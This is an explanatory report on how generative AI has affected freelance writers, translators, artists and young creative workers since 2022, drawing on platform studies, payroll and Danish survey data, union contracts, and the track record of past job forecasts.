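If better freelancers were hit harder, one reason may be that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a good reputation. The same economists suggest this in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. Their paper adds that the better freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices significantly after the AI tools appeared. Both explanations are plausible, but the economists couldn't test them because they had no data on which freelancers used AI.

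### Fewer job posts

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured demand more directly by counting the jobs clients posted, using about 1.2 million fixed-price posts on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Their comparison group was data entry, audio and video work, which they expected ChatGPT to affect less.

In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing fell by 30 percent relative to a comparison group, those for software and web development by 21 percent, and those for engineering by 10 percent. Estimates of the fall in writing from three other statistical methods ranged from 21 to 32 percent. After the image generators appeared, posts for graphic design fell by 18 percent and those for 3D modelling by 16 percent. Posts fell more for the kinds of work that people more often searched for on Google alongside "ChatGPT", which supports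 the view that the chatbot was responsible.

Paid work may have fallen by less than the 30 percent drop in posts. Clients on this platform hired someone for as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted, and those who stopped posting may have been mostly casual clients who seldom hired anyone. The 14 percent fall in jobs on Upwork may therefore be compatible with the 30 percent fall in posts here, especially since the Upwork data end three months earlier.

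Competition for the remaining jobs increased. Among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, bids per post rose by 8.6 percent in writing, software and engineering combined, which cuts the average bidder's chance of winning by about 8 percent. The same clients' maximum budgets rose by 5.7 percent, and their posts listed 0.5 percent more skills, the study's measure of complexity. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* concludes that the remaining jobs are more complex and better paid.

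### Which skills lost and gained demand

"Writing" ranges from novels to the "about us" page of a plumber's website. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups by the skills they required. They labelled each group using a language model and their own checks. They called 12 groups substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with a chatbot could do the work about as well as an expert. They called another 59 complementary, meaning that a chatbot could at least halve an expert's time but couldn't replace the expert. They used the other 45 for comparison.

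After ChatGPT's release, job posts for substitutable skills such as blog writing fell by 24 percent relative to the comparison group. Part of that gap came from a 17 percent rise in the comparison group's posts, so the study's coefficients imply that substitutable posts themselves fell by about 11 percent. (The paper's figure is 7 percent because it adds the two percentages instead of compounding them.)

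| Type of work | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Writing about real estate | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content | −20% |
| Machine learning | +24% to +29% |
| AI chatbots | +179% |

Estimates for single groups are uncertain, and the paper gives two figures for machine learning, but the general pattern is plausible. Short, formulaic texts declined most, while fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant decline. The editing result is slightly at odds with the Upwork study, which counted editors among the affected workers but didn't report their losses separately from writers'.

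The fall in posts also varied with the length of the job. Posts for substitutable jobs lasting up to three weeks fell by 25 percent. For longer jobs, the estimated falls ranged from 6 to 13 percent, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. A writer with a six-month contract to produce a company's newsletter was probably safer than one who relied on one-off articles.

How novices fared depended on the field. Clients on this platform can specify whether they want a cheap novice, an intermediate worker or a veteran. In writing and translation, posts fell by 17 percent for novices, 24 percent for intermediate workers and 26 percent for veterans, but the differences between these figures are well within the margin of error. In the complementary fields, such as web development, posts for novices fell by 15 percent while posts for experienced people hardly changed.

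Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies gave AI tools to their own junior staff and then had less need for cheap outside help, but they have no company data to confirm this. If this is happening, a displaced copywriter would find it harder to move into web development, because she would start there as a novice.

### Whether complex work gained

Several other sources are more optimistic about skilled work than the Upwork study. *Who Is AI Replacing?* found more complex and better-paid jobs. Upwork said that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) argues that freelancers with complex expertise are adapting by using AI to add to that expertise.

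Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The Upwork study ranked freelancers by their past success, while Demirci and colleagues measured the complexity and budgets of job posts. A copyeditor may be highly rated for doing simple jobs well, so she can lose work even as the average remaining job becomes more complex.

Average pay per job can also rise without any increase in the number of well-paid jobs. Suppose clients post 50 simple jobs at $50 and 50 complex ones at $150, so the average is $100. If ChatGPT reduces the simple jobs to 25 and the complex ones to 45, the average rises to about $114, even though there are a tenth fewer complex jobs.

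The two studies also categorize work differently. Software and web development made up about three-quarters of the posts in the group where Demirci and colleagues found higher budgets, and writing only about a fifth. For substitutable work alone, which is mostly writing and translation, Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in budgets, though they estimated a fall of about 12 percent. Complexity rose by only 0.5 percent, or one extra skill in every 33 posts if a typical post lists six.

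The main studies' data all end between April and September 2023, so the difference in periods explains little of the conflict between them. By then GPT-4 had been available to paying users since March, but many people still used the weaker free version of ChatGPT. None of these studies covers the far more capable models released since, so the later claims from Upwork and Stephany could describe a real change in the market. But Upwork earns money from freelancers' work and has a reason to sound encouraging, and growth in AI-related jobs doesn't show that former copywriters got them.

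The evidence suggests that skill and a good reputation didn't protect writers from losing work in 2023, and that most of the clearly growing work was technical. Some freelancers did change course. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT let programmers take on more programming tasks. Yiu, Seamans and Raj examined millions of records from a leading platform, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that ChatGPT changed how freelancers competed for jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which summarises the same research, adds that falling demand led some workers to leave the platform.

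These findings are consistent with the Swedish registers, in which the best-paid workers in declining occupations lost little. The registers followed people into their next jobs, whereas Upwork's records cover only work done through the site. A successful copywriter with good contacts is well placed to replace her Upwork income with a staff job, but Upwork's records would show only the lost income.

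*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, cites the Upwork research as suggesting that higher-quality freelancers were less affected, but that research found the opposite.

Newer research focuses more on how freelancers use AI. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who depend on AI risk a spiral in which the market values their skills less and the struggle to earn a living leaves them less time to learn new ones deeply. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews in Bangladesh, calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind", because the tool they use at work also competes with them. Such studies can explain why a freelancer's position might be getting worse even when they have plenty of work, but they can't establish how many freelancers this affects.

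### Translators

Translators have competed with free software much longer than copywriters have. Google released its Translate service as a phone app in 2010. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because tools like this had already affected it.

In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment declined where people used Google Translate more. This comparison could mislead, because places with many foreign-language speakers may differ in other ways that affect translators. The result held when they used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences how much people use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for foreign-language skills in general.

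Yet translation was growing for most of this time. The OECD reported in 2023 that the number of language professionals in the United States had almost tripled over 20 years, and that advances in machine translation between 2015 and 2019 had not replaced their work. Both findings can be true. If employment in a city would have risen by 50 percent without the app but rose by 40 percent with it, the app held back job growth even though no translator had to leave.

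More recently, the occupation has begun to shrink. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of translators fell markedly over five years. By 2026, it reports, their share of US employment was almost 20 percent below its peak, and their pay had fallen relative to other workers'. It suggests that an imperfect tool may not replace specialists overnight, but often first reduces demand for new work and lowers its perceived value.

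Change was faster on the freelance platforms. Qiao and colleagues compared translators with web developers from May 2022 to October 2023. According to the review *AI and jobs*, translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average after ChatGPT's release, although some freelancers adapted by offering services that complemented AI. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for translation between Western European languages fell significantly more than demand for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which chatbots handled less well. The advantage for translators of those languages depends on the models remaining weak in them.

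Brookings cites a study in which eBay's automatic translation significantly increased cross-border sales. The gains went to small exporters and their customers. Sellers who list products in another language with one click don't hire translators, even when their sales grow.

Many translators now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. The OECD warned that this shift could lower their pay. Fatsea similarly argues in *Behind the Screen* that machine translation may affect translators' tasks and job quality more than the number of jobs.

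A post-editor's earnings depend on whether the time saved makes up for the lower rate. In an invented example, a translator used to earn 10 cents a word and finish 2,500 words a day, for $250. If the client pays 5 cents a word for post-editing, she has to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same. If the draft is poor and she manages only 4,000, she earns $200. The client may see a nearly finished text and pay accordingly, but the translator still has to check each sentence against the original for errors. In Autor and Thompson's terms, she may be left with the expert task, but that helps her pay only if clients recognise it as expert work.

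Good data on post-editing rates are scarce. The fall in translators' relative pay in the United States can't substitute for them, because it could come from lower rates or from well-paid translators leaving.

It is equally hard to say who left. A 20 percent fall in the occupation's share of employment over five years would be a little over 4 percent a year, which attrition alone could explain without any working translator losing her job. Many freelancers in their forties giving up because their clients had switched to machine translation could also explain it. To tell which happened, researchers would need to follow individual translators, including the self-employed, through tax records starting before 2020.

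## Staff, union members and newcomers in creative work since 2022

Freelance writers on Upwork lost work and income within months of ChatGPT's release. Newspapers, studios and advertising agencies also employ writers and designers on salaries, and national surveys and payroll records help show whether these staff lost work or income too.

### Artists' earnings in national data

Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, ranked American artistic occupations by how much of their work a language model could do or help with, then checked whether the more exposed occupations fared differently than the less exposed ones after ChatGPT appeared. The data cover 2017 to 2024 and come from an employer survey, which counts payroll jobs, and a Census Bureau household survey, which also includes self-employed people.

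Makridis found little sign that earnings had fallen for artists exposed to AI. The estimates through 2023 were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. The employment results were mixed. In some versions of the analysis, jobs grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023. Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields* reports that exposed artists' earnings rose modestly in 2023 and that the gain faded somewhat in 2024.

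A general collapse in artists' pay before 2025 therefore looks unlikely, but the study is weaker evidence about the artists most at risk. Its index measures exposure to language models, so it may rank illustrators too low, since they compete mainly with image generators. Another problem is that the comparison group includes dancers and musicians, who were still returning to work in the few years after theatres and concert halls closed in 2020. Their recovery could make job growth in the more exposed occupations look weak even if AI had no effect.

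Neither survey follows the same artists from year to year, so average earnings could also have held up because low earners left.

Semafor's *AI is changing how artists work, research says* reports that even the artists most exposed to AI worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022, and concludes that AI wasn't reducing their workload. Longer hours aren't necessarily good news, though, because pay may not rise with them. If an artist still earns $50,000 a year but works 1,900 hours instead of 1,800, her hourly pay falls by about 5 percent.

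Makridis also used a Gallup panel that surveyed the same workers repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. Artists mostly used AI for ideas and supporting tasks, and on average their job satisfaction and burnout changed little when they adopted it. The 378 verified professionals surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) were far more negative, reporting added stress, fewer job opportunities, and pressure from bosses and clients to use AI.

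Most of those 378 artists strongly opposed generative AI, so they may have been quick to blame it, though some may oppose it because they had already lost work to it. The two findings are also compatible, since a staff illustrator can keep her salary and still see fewer openings elsewhere.

### Journalists and marketing staff in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2024, across 11 occupations that included journalists and marketing professionals. They linked the answers to monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared people who used AI chatbots at work with people in the same occupations who didn't, before and after November 2022.

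Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours after allowing for earlier differences in pay, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Chatbot users did earn more than similar non-users, by about 9 percent if their employers encouraged them to use the tools and 4 percent if not. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so a simple comparison of the two groups could have been misleading.

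One reason may be that users saved only about 3 percent of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Most of those who saved time spent it on other tasks at work.

| | Journalists | Marketing professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in 2024 | 325 | 1,781 |
| Users who saved time | 67% | 90% |
| Average working time saved by users | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Users who reported better quality | 39% | 70% |
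| Workers aged 22–25 in October 2022 | 532 of 9,620 | 1,470 of 22,043 |

Marketing staff are the better test because they saved the most time of any group and many negotiate their pay individually. Their earnings didn't change significantly either, although estimates for single occupations are imprecise. The paper reports no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, but its published breakdown leaves out journalists.

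This method would miss a loss that affected everyone in an occupation. If chatbots lowered all journalists' pay by the same amount, users and non-users would still look alike. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that the 11 occupations together accounted for a steady 20 percent of Danish hours and earnings. But journalists were only about 2 percent of the workers in those occupations, and marketing staff about 5 percent, so a sharp fall in either would hardly have changed the total.

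More reassuringly, more than 95 percent of workers in each occupation said chatbots had not affected their earnings. However, these records cover employees, so they provide little evidence about what freelance journalists earn.

Some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This doesn't show that chatbots helped, because people often change occupation for better pay, and the economists compared these switchers with all workers instead of with switchers who didn't use AI. The link between using chatbots and changing occupation was also strongest in IT support, not in creative work.

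### Fewer young workers on the payroll

In the United States, the clearest change since 2022 is among the youngest workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The study followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

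Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 percent gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

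Firms made this change mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before, and base pay changed little. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 18 to 22 when ChatGPT appeared, so nearly all of them were newcomers.

The opposite happened in stock photography and on Pixiv, where newcomers using the new tool arrived in large numbers and incumbents lost sales or viewers. Anyone could upload pictures to those sites, whereas employers choose whom to hire. When they need fewer people, not hiring someone new is usually easier than dismissing someone they know.

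The exposed groups in these figures include accountants and software developers as well as graphic designers, art directors, producers and public relations specialists, so a designer's chances could be better or worse than the average for her group.

The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI rather than work through them with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, gained through practice. A new designer may know the software and the rules of layout but not yet what a particular client will reject. The theory fits the age pattern, but the measure of codified knowledge relies heavily on formal education, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI from other problems in graduate jobs.

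Education is also the most serious problem for the main result. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after the economists allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is closer to AI's effect if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

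Other explanations for the decline look weaker. Allowing for sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, but by late 2022 they were roughly back to where they had been before, so the end of the boom can't explain most of the later fall.

The decline may be smaller nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's household survey. For professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps were similar in the two sources, at 23 and 21 points. Design studios, advertising agencies, publishers and film companies mostly belong to the professional and information sectors, so the ADP figures may represent creative employers better than the economy overall.

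Danish data give stronger reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. Early-career employment in Denmark also fell in several exposed occupations, including journalism and marketing. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that the share of young workers fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. They estimated that such workplaces could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in that share.

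This is good evidence that firms weren't using chatbots to replace their own junior staff on a large scale by the end of 2024. It doesn't rule out AI as an indirect cause. An advertising agency might stop hiring juniors because its clients now write their own copy with AI, whether or not the agency uses it. Employers might also hold back on hiring because they expect better tools soon.

### How beginners learned the trade

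An occupation's total employment can look healthy even as it takes in fewer beginners. If the number of Danish journalists aged 22 to 25 had fallen by a fifth while the number of older ones stayed the same, only 106 jobs would have disappeared, about 1 percent of the total. In the American payroll data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

Junior jobs also train people for senior ones, so their loss affects more than the people who fail to get them. A young artist at a game studio draws barrels and fences, an art director returns the drawings with corrections, and after some years the artist can correct other people's work. Japanese recruiters already see fewer openings for this kind of simple art.

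A studio can have a good reason to stop training people even if it will need experienced artists later. Suppose a junior costs $45,000 in salary and $10,000 of a senior artist's time, and produces routine work worth $50,000. The studio loses $5,000 on her in the first year but expects to make it back as she improves. If software can do the same work for $5,000, her first-year output is worth only $5,000 to the studio, and the loss rises to $50,000.

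A studio that pays to train a new artist may not get that money back, because a rival that trained nobody can hire her as soon as she is skilled. Each studio is therefore tempted to leave training to others, and the trade could end up with too few experienced artists.

People already in these jobs might benefit from this for a while, since a shortage of experienced workers should raise their pay. New York's printers kept their guaranteed jobs while almost no younger printers joined them. Their trade hardly needed successors because it was disappearing, but a trade that still needs art directors in 2040 will have to train them.

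AI could also make training easier. Juniors can ask a chatbot questions they once had to save for a busy colleague, and they might start on harder work sooner. Humlum and Vestergaard found a link between chatbot use and changing occupation, which would fit this, because people in unfamiliar jobs have the most to ask. But a chatbot's answer isn't the same as having an editor explain why a paragraph should be cut. It may take a decade to find out which effect is larger, because a shortage of experienced people would appear only as today's veterans leave.

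### Why the freelancers' losses barely show

Differences in scale explain some of the apparent conflict between the freelance sites and the national figures. The average writer in the Upwork study lost about $9 a month on the site. For someone who earns $5,000 a month in total, that is about 0.2 percent, too small for a national survey to detect. The few who relied on Upwork for most of their income could have suffered badly without changing the average much.

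The studies also made different comparisons. When a client stops buying blog posts, writers lose work whether or not they use AI. The Upwork study could detect that loss, but the Danish study couldn't because it compared chatbot users with non-users.

In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed American occupations after ChatGPT's release, compared with a weighted mix of other occupations chosen to match their earlier trend. AI may have made the workers more productive, but average pay also rises when firms stop hiring beginners, who earn the least.

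Most of this evidence is now old. The main studies of freelance sites end in 2023, and the Danish records and Makridis's earnings data end in 2024, before the release of far more capable models. The ADP records, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab continues to update in its *Canaries dashboard*, run to June 2026. They show that experienced staff were still holding their position then, but they exclude freelancers.

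### What writers and actors won

American screenwriters, screen actors and video-game performers have contracts that limit how employers use AI. The writers and screen actors went on strike in 2023. The writers' contract from that year was due to run until 1 May 2026 and the screen actors' until 30 June 2026, so the terms described here are those of the first three years.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract allows AI in scriptwriting but limits how studios can use it. AI can't count as a writer, and text it generates can't count as source material, so a studio can't use an AI-generated draft to reduce a writer's credit. A studio has to tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, and it can't require them to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

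The same contract may protect jobs more directly by setting minimum numbers of writers for television series. A series of seven to twelve episodes generally needs at least five writers, unless one person writes all of it. As with Broadway's minimum orchestras, a producer who uses software to draft scripts still has to pay the minimum staff. The rule may also preserve some places for beginners, though producers can fill them with experienced writers.

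The screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of an actor's face, body or voice. A producer must get the actor's consent and describe the intended use. If an actor hired for a film lets a replica perform some of her scenes, the producer pays her for the days she would otherwise have worked. The producer saves little on her wages as a result, but may still save on sets and crew. Producers also can't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required minimum number.

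These rules protect well-known actors better than unknown ones. A star can refuse consent and still get the part, while a beginner may fear losing the job. The rules are weakest against synthetic performers, invented characters that don't resemble any particular actor. A producer who wants to use one in place of a human has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but the union has no veto.

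Video-game performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025 and approved a new contract in July 2025. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Without that last rule, a game company could keep generating a striking actor's voice from old recordings.

In May 2025, the game *Fortnite* introduced an AI version of Darth Vader's voice with permission from the family of James Earl Jones, the actor who had made it famous. SAG-AFTRA filed a labour charge because the company behind the game hadn't bargained with the union first. The family's consent didn't protect the other actors who had previously been paid to imitate Jones in games.

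The contracts cover only work for employers that have signed them. Most freelance illustrators, translators and copywriters have no equivalent and can't easily negotiate one. American law treats screenwriters and actors as employees for collective bargaining, but independent contractors who agree on common terms risk breaking antitrust law.

It is hard to tell how many jobs the AI terms have saved. The Writers Guild counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. The strike took up part of that season and studios were commissioning fewer series, so the fall isn't good evidence about AI. It does show that a minimum staff of five writers doesn't protect jobs on a series the studio doesn't make. A fairer test would compare the number of writers per episode on union and non-union productions, and check how many of those writers were in their first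 job.

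## How forecasts for creative occupations turned out

In the 1990s, people, mainly high-school students but also career changers, could use the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a US government guide to about 250 occupations, to judge which jobs would last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' press release for one edition, *1998-99 Edition of the Occupational Outlook Handbook Published* (1998), listed desktop publishing specialists, who arranged pages on a computer, among the country's fastest-growing occupations.

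### Desktop publishers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics made three very similar projections in a row, the last of which is in *Fastest Growing Occupations, 2000-2010 time period*.

| Period | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs at the end | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2006 | about 30,000 | about 52,000 | 74% |
| 1998–2008 | 26,000 | 44,000 | 73% |
| 2000–2010 | 38,000 | 63,300 | 67% |

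Desktop publishing also paid relatively well, ranking in the second-highest quarter of occupations by hourly earnings, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *More than two-thirds of projected fastest growing occupations* (1999). It must have seemed an obvious job to move into for a typesetter whose work was disappearing.

But employment soon fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 34,280 desktop publishers in its 2002 survey of employers, 29,910 in May 2005 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*), and 7,090 in May 2020.

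These counts aren't directly comparable with the projections, because the survey leaves out self-employed people and the projections include them. The bureau also changed its occupational categories in 1999, which probably explains much of the jump from 26,000 jobs in 1998 to 38,000 in 2000.

Even allowing for both problems, the forecast was wrong. A fifth of desktop publishers were self-employed in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers*. If the share was the same in 2005, the total that year was about 37,400, slightly below the figure for 2000. Steady growth toward 63,300 would have brought it to about 49,000. By 2025, 4,600 jobs were left, including the self-employed.

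The bureau correctly saw that desktop publishing was spreading, but it expected specialists to keep doing the work. In its current guide, the bureau says that graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly do the layout themselves, and that organizations print less.

An invented example shows how a new tool can create a specialist job and later remove it. Suppose everyone earns the same hourly wage, and a designer needs 15 minutes to explain a page to a desktop publisher and check the result. With early software, the desktop publisher lays out the page in an hour, while the designer, who barely knows the program, would take three hours. Handing the page over takes 75 minutes of paid time instead of 180, so the firm hires a desktop publisher.

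Ten years later the software is easier to use, and laying out the page takes the desktop publisher 15 minutes and the designer 20. Handing the page over would take 30 minutes in total, so the designer lays it out herself and the desktop publisher loses the work.

The change in training requirements fits this explanation. In 1998 the bureau said desktop publishers needed long-term on-the-job training, whereas now they need about a month. But they also typically need an associate's degree, so some of the learning may have moved to college.

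Early in the decline of desktop publishing, a forecaster could have wrongly concluded that the occupation was moving into new industries. Between 2002 and 2005, publishers and printing firms cut 5,480 desktop publishing jobs, but the total fell by only 4,370, so other employers must have added about 1,100. Advertising firms, for example, went from 1,330 jobs to 1,570. By 2020, advertising and public relations firms together employed 220 desktop publishers.

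### Photo labs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics misjudged how quickly photo-lab customers would give up film. Its 2004–05 handbook forecast little or no growth in photo-lab employment to 2012 in its summary and slower than average growth in its detailed outlook, but did not forecast a fall in either. The bureau knew that digital cameras would reduce the demand for film processing, but it expected most casual photographers to keep using film. It also thought that population growth and disposable cameras would bring the labs more work.

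Four years later, in its 2008–09 handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted a rapid decline, from 73,000 jobs in 2006 to 40,000 in 2016. It expected the number of machine operators to halve and the number of retouchers and other process workers to fall by 36 percent.

The new forecast was accurate for a while. A steady decline to the 40,000 jobs projected for 2016 would have left about 54,000 in 2011, and the employer survey counted 50,570 that year. (Self-employment matters less here, since the survey and the handbook differed by only 3 percent in 2002.) The decline then accelerated, and in 2020 the survey counted 8,880 lab workers, less than a quarter of the 2016 projection.

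The bureau had made a similar mistake about typists. In 1984 its analysts predicted that word processors would reduce the need for typists, but they underestimated the decline, according to *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* by Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri.

The bureau's projections have a better record overall. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) found that they had captured broad occupational trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over time. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) found them mostly about as accurate as extending past trends, but *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt, 2010) concluded that on the whole they had beaten such simple methods.

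Wyatt could check only about half of the occupations because the categories had changed. Another revision, in 2010, made 81 of 840 occupations impossible to compare, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Occupations that technology is transforming are probably more likely to be redefined, so these evaluations may miss some of the worst forecasting errors.

### Frey and Osborne on creative work

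The best-known forecast of automation came from two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand, with help from other machine-learning researchers. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then took nine ratings for each occupation from a government database, covering dexterity, cramped workspaces, originality, knowledge of the fine arts and social skills such as persuasion. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels for the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations.

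| Occupation | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Photographers | 2.1% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% |
| Editors | 5.5% |
| Musicians and singers | 7.4% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Desktop publishers | 16% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Proofreaders | 84% |
| Technical writers | 89% |
| Prepress technicians | 97% |
| Photo-lab workers | 99% |

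The low figures for artists and writers depended on Frey and Osborne's assumption that it is hard to state what people value in a picture or a poem clearly enough to put it into a program. They thought a program could produce something new fairly easily, and noted that software could already draw and compose. But they considered it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated "in the next decades" unless engineers solved the problem of specifying what people value.

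Image and text generators largely avoided the problem by learning from enormous numbers of existing pictures and texts, so nobody had to write down what made a picture good. Frey and Osborne had argued that, with enough data, computers could do almost any task except a few kinds that posed special obstacles. They mistakenly counted creative work among those exceptions.

Frey and Osborne's test of the model could not have revealed this mistake. On labelled occupations left out of its training, the model reproduced their labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but this only showed that their judgements were consistent with the ratings. The estimates for photographers, writers and illustrators also relied on the same view of creativity, so if that view was wrong, they were all likely to be too low.

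Even so, events have not refuted the 4.2 percent figure for illustrators. It refers to complete automation, many illustrators are still working, and two decades from 2013 is 2033. Frey and Osborne also said plainly that they weren't estimating how many jobs would actually be automated. Osborne was less cautious in slides for a talk, where he gave the horizon as 2030 and wrote, "We find creative jobs to be non-automatable."

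Clients can cut illustrators' fees or buy fewer pictures long before a machine can do everything an illustrator does. Anyone who read 4.2 percent as the chance that computers would damage an illustrator's career would have been badly misled, because the figure covered only complete automation.

The study's nine ratings also did not measure whether people in other occupations could take over the work. Desktop publishers, for example, had an estimated automation risk of only 16 percent, but their payroll employment fell by 76 percent between 2005 and 2020, partly before the study appeared.

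Frey and Osborne revisited the subject after ChatGPT appeared, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, they still considered creative jobs less prone to automation, but warned that easier content creation could increase competition and lower wages for creative professionals. Their forecast of more competition fits the evidence from Pixiv and the stock-image site much better than the 2013 probabilities do, although newcomers had already been posting AI images for a year by October 2023.

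They also expected companies to use AI mainly for existing product lines and didn't think it would be "game-changing for creativity", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts*. Even if they are right, artists have little reason to feel reassured, because many of them earn their living from existing product lines.

### Forecasts of AI progress

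Frey and Osborne were not the only forecasters to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that most had predicted slower progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

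Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

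Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

Todd had a stake in this conclusion, having been accused of hype in 2025 for arguing that AI might match humans by 2030. But the main examples are predictions with specific dates and clear outcomes, and they include Todd's own misses. A more serious limitation is that many of them concern mathematics and programming, so they don't show how well anyone predicted progress in illustration or music.

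Most of the same forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. If they had seen the correct FrontierMath scores in advance, their employment forecasts might well have been worse, because it would have been natural to expect such capable machines to put many people out of work quickly.

Knowing what AI will be able to do is therefore not enough to predict who will lose work. Someone in 2021 who knew exactly what pictures AI would be able to make in 2026 would still have had to work out whether clients would accept them, how many more pictures clients would want at a lower price, and who would make them. On Pixiv, very few existing illustrators switched to AI images, and newcomers made most of the AI content. A forecaster might reasonably have expected illustrators to adopt the tool, since they know most about pictures.

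A forecaster would also have had to predict how employers would cut back. In the American payroll data, firms in exposed occupations mostly hired fewer young people and kept their experienced staff. Firms could have used the same software and dismissed their older designers instead.

### Errors that recur

Forecasters often treat an occupation as a fixed set of tasks, though both the tasks and the official definition can change within ten years. Wyatt gives the example of the bureau's count of managers in the United States, which fell from 8.3 million in 1998 to 5.9 million in 2006, most likely because the bureau had adopted a narrower definition of a manager.

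Forecasters also tend to overlook who will take over a task when it becomes easier. This can make a forecast too optimistic about the people who operate a new tool as well as the people it replaces. Japanese game recruiters, for example, report growing demand for art directors who can correct AI images. That demand may last, because correcting images takes judgement as well as knowledge of the software. But if the tools become easy enough for a game's other designers to make the corrections, some of those jobs could be lost, as many desktop publishing jobs were.

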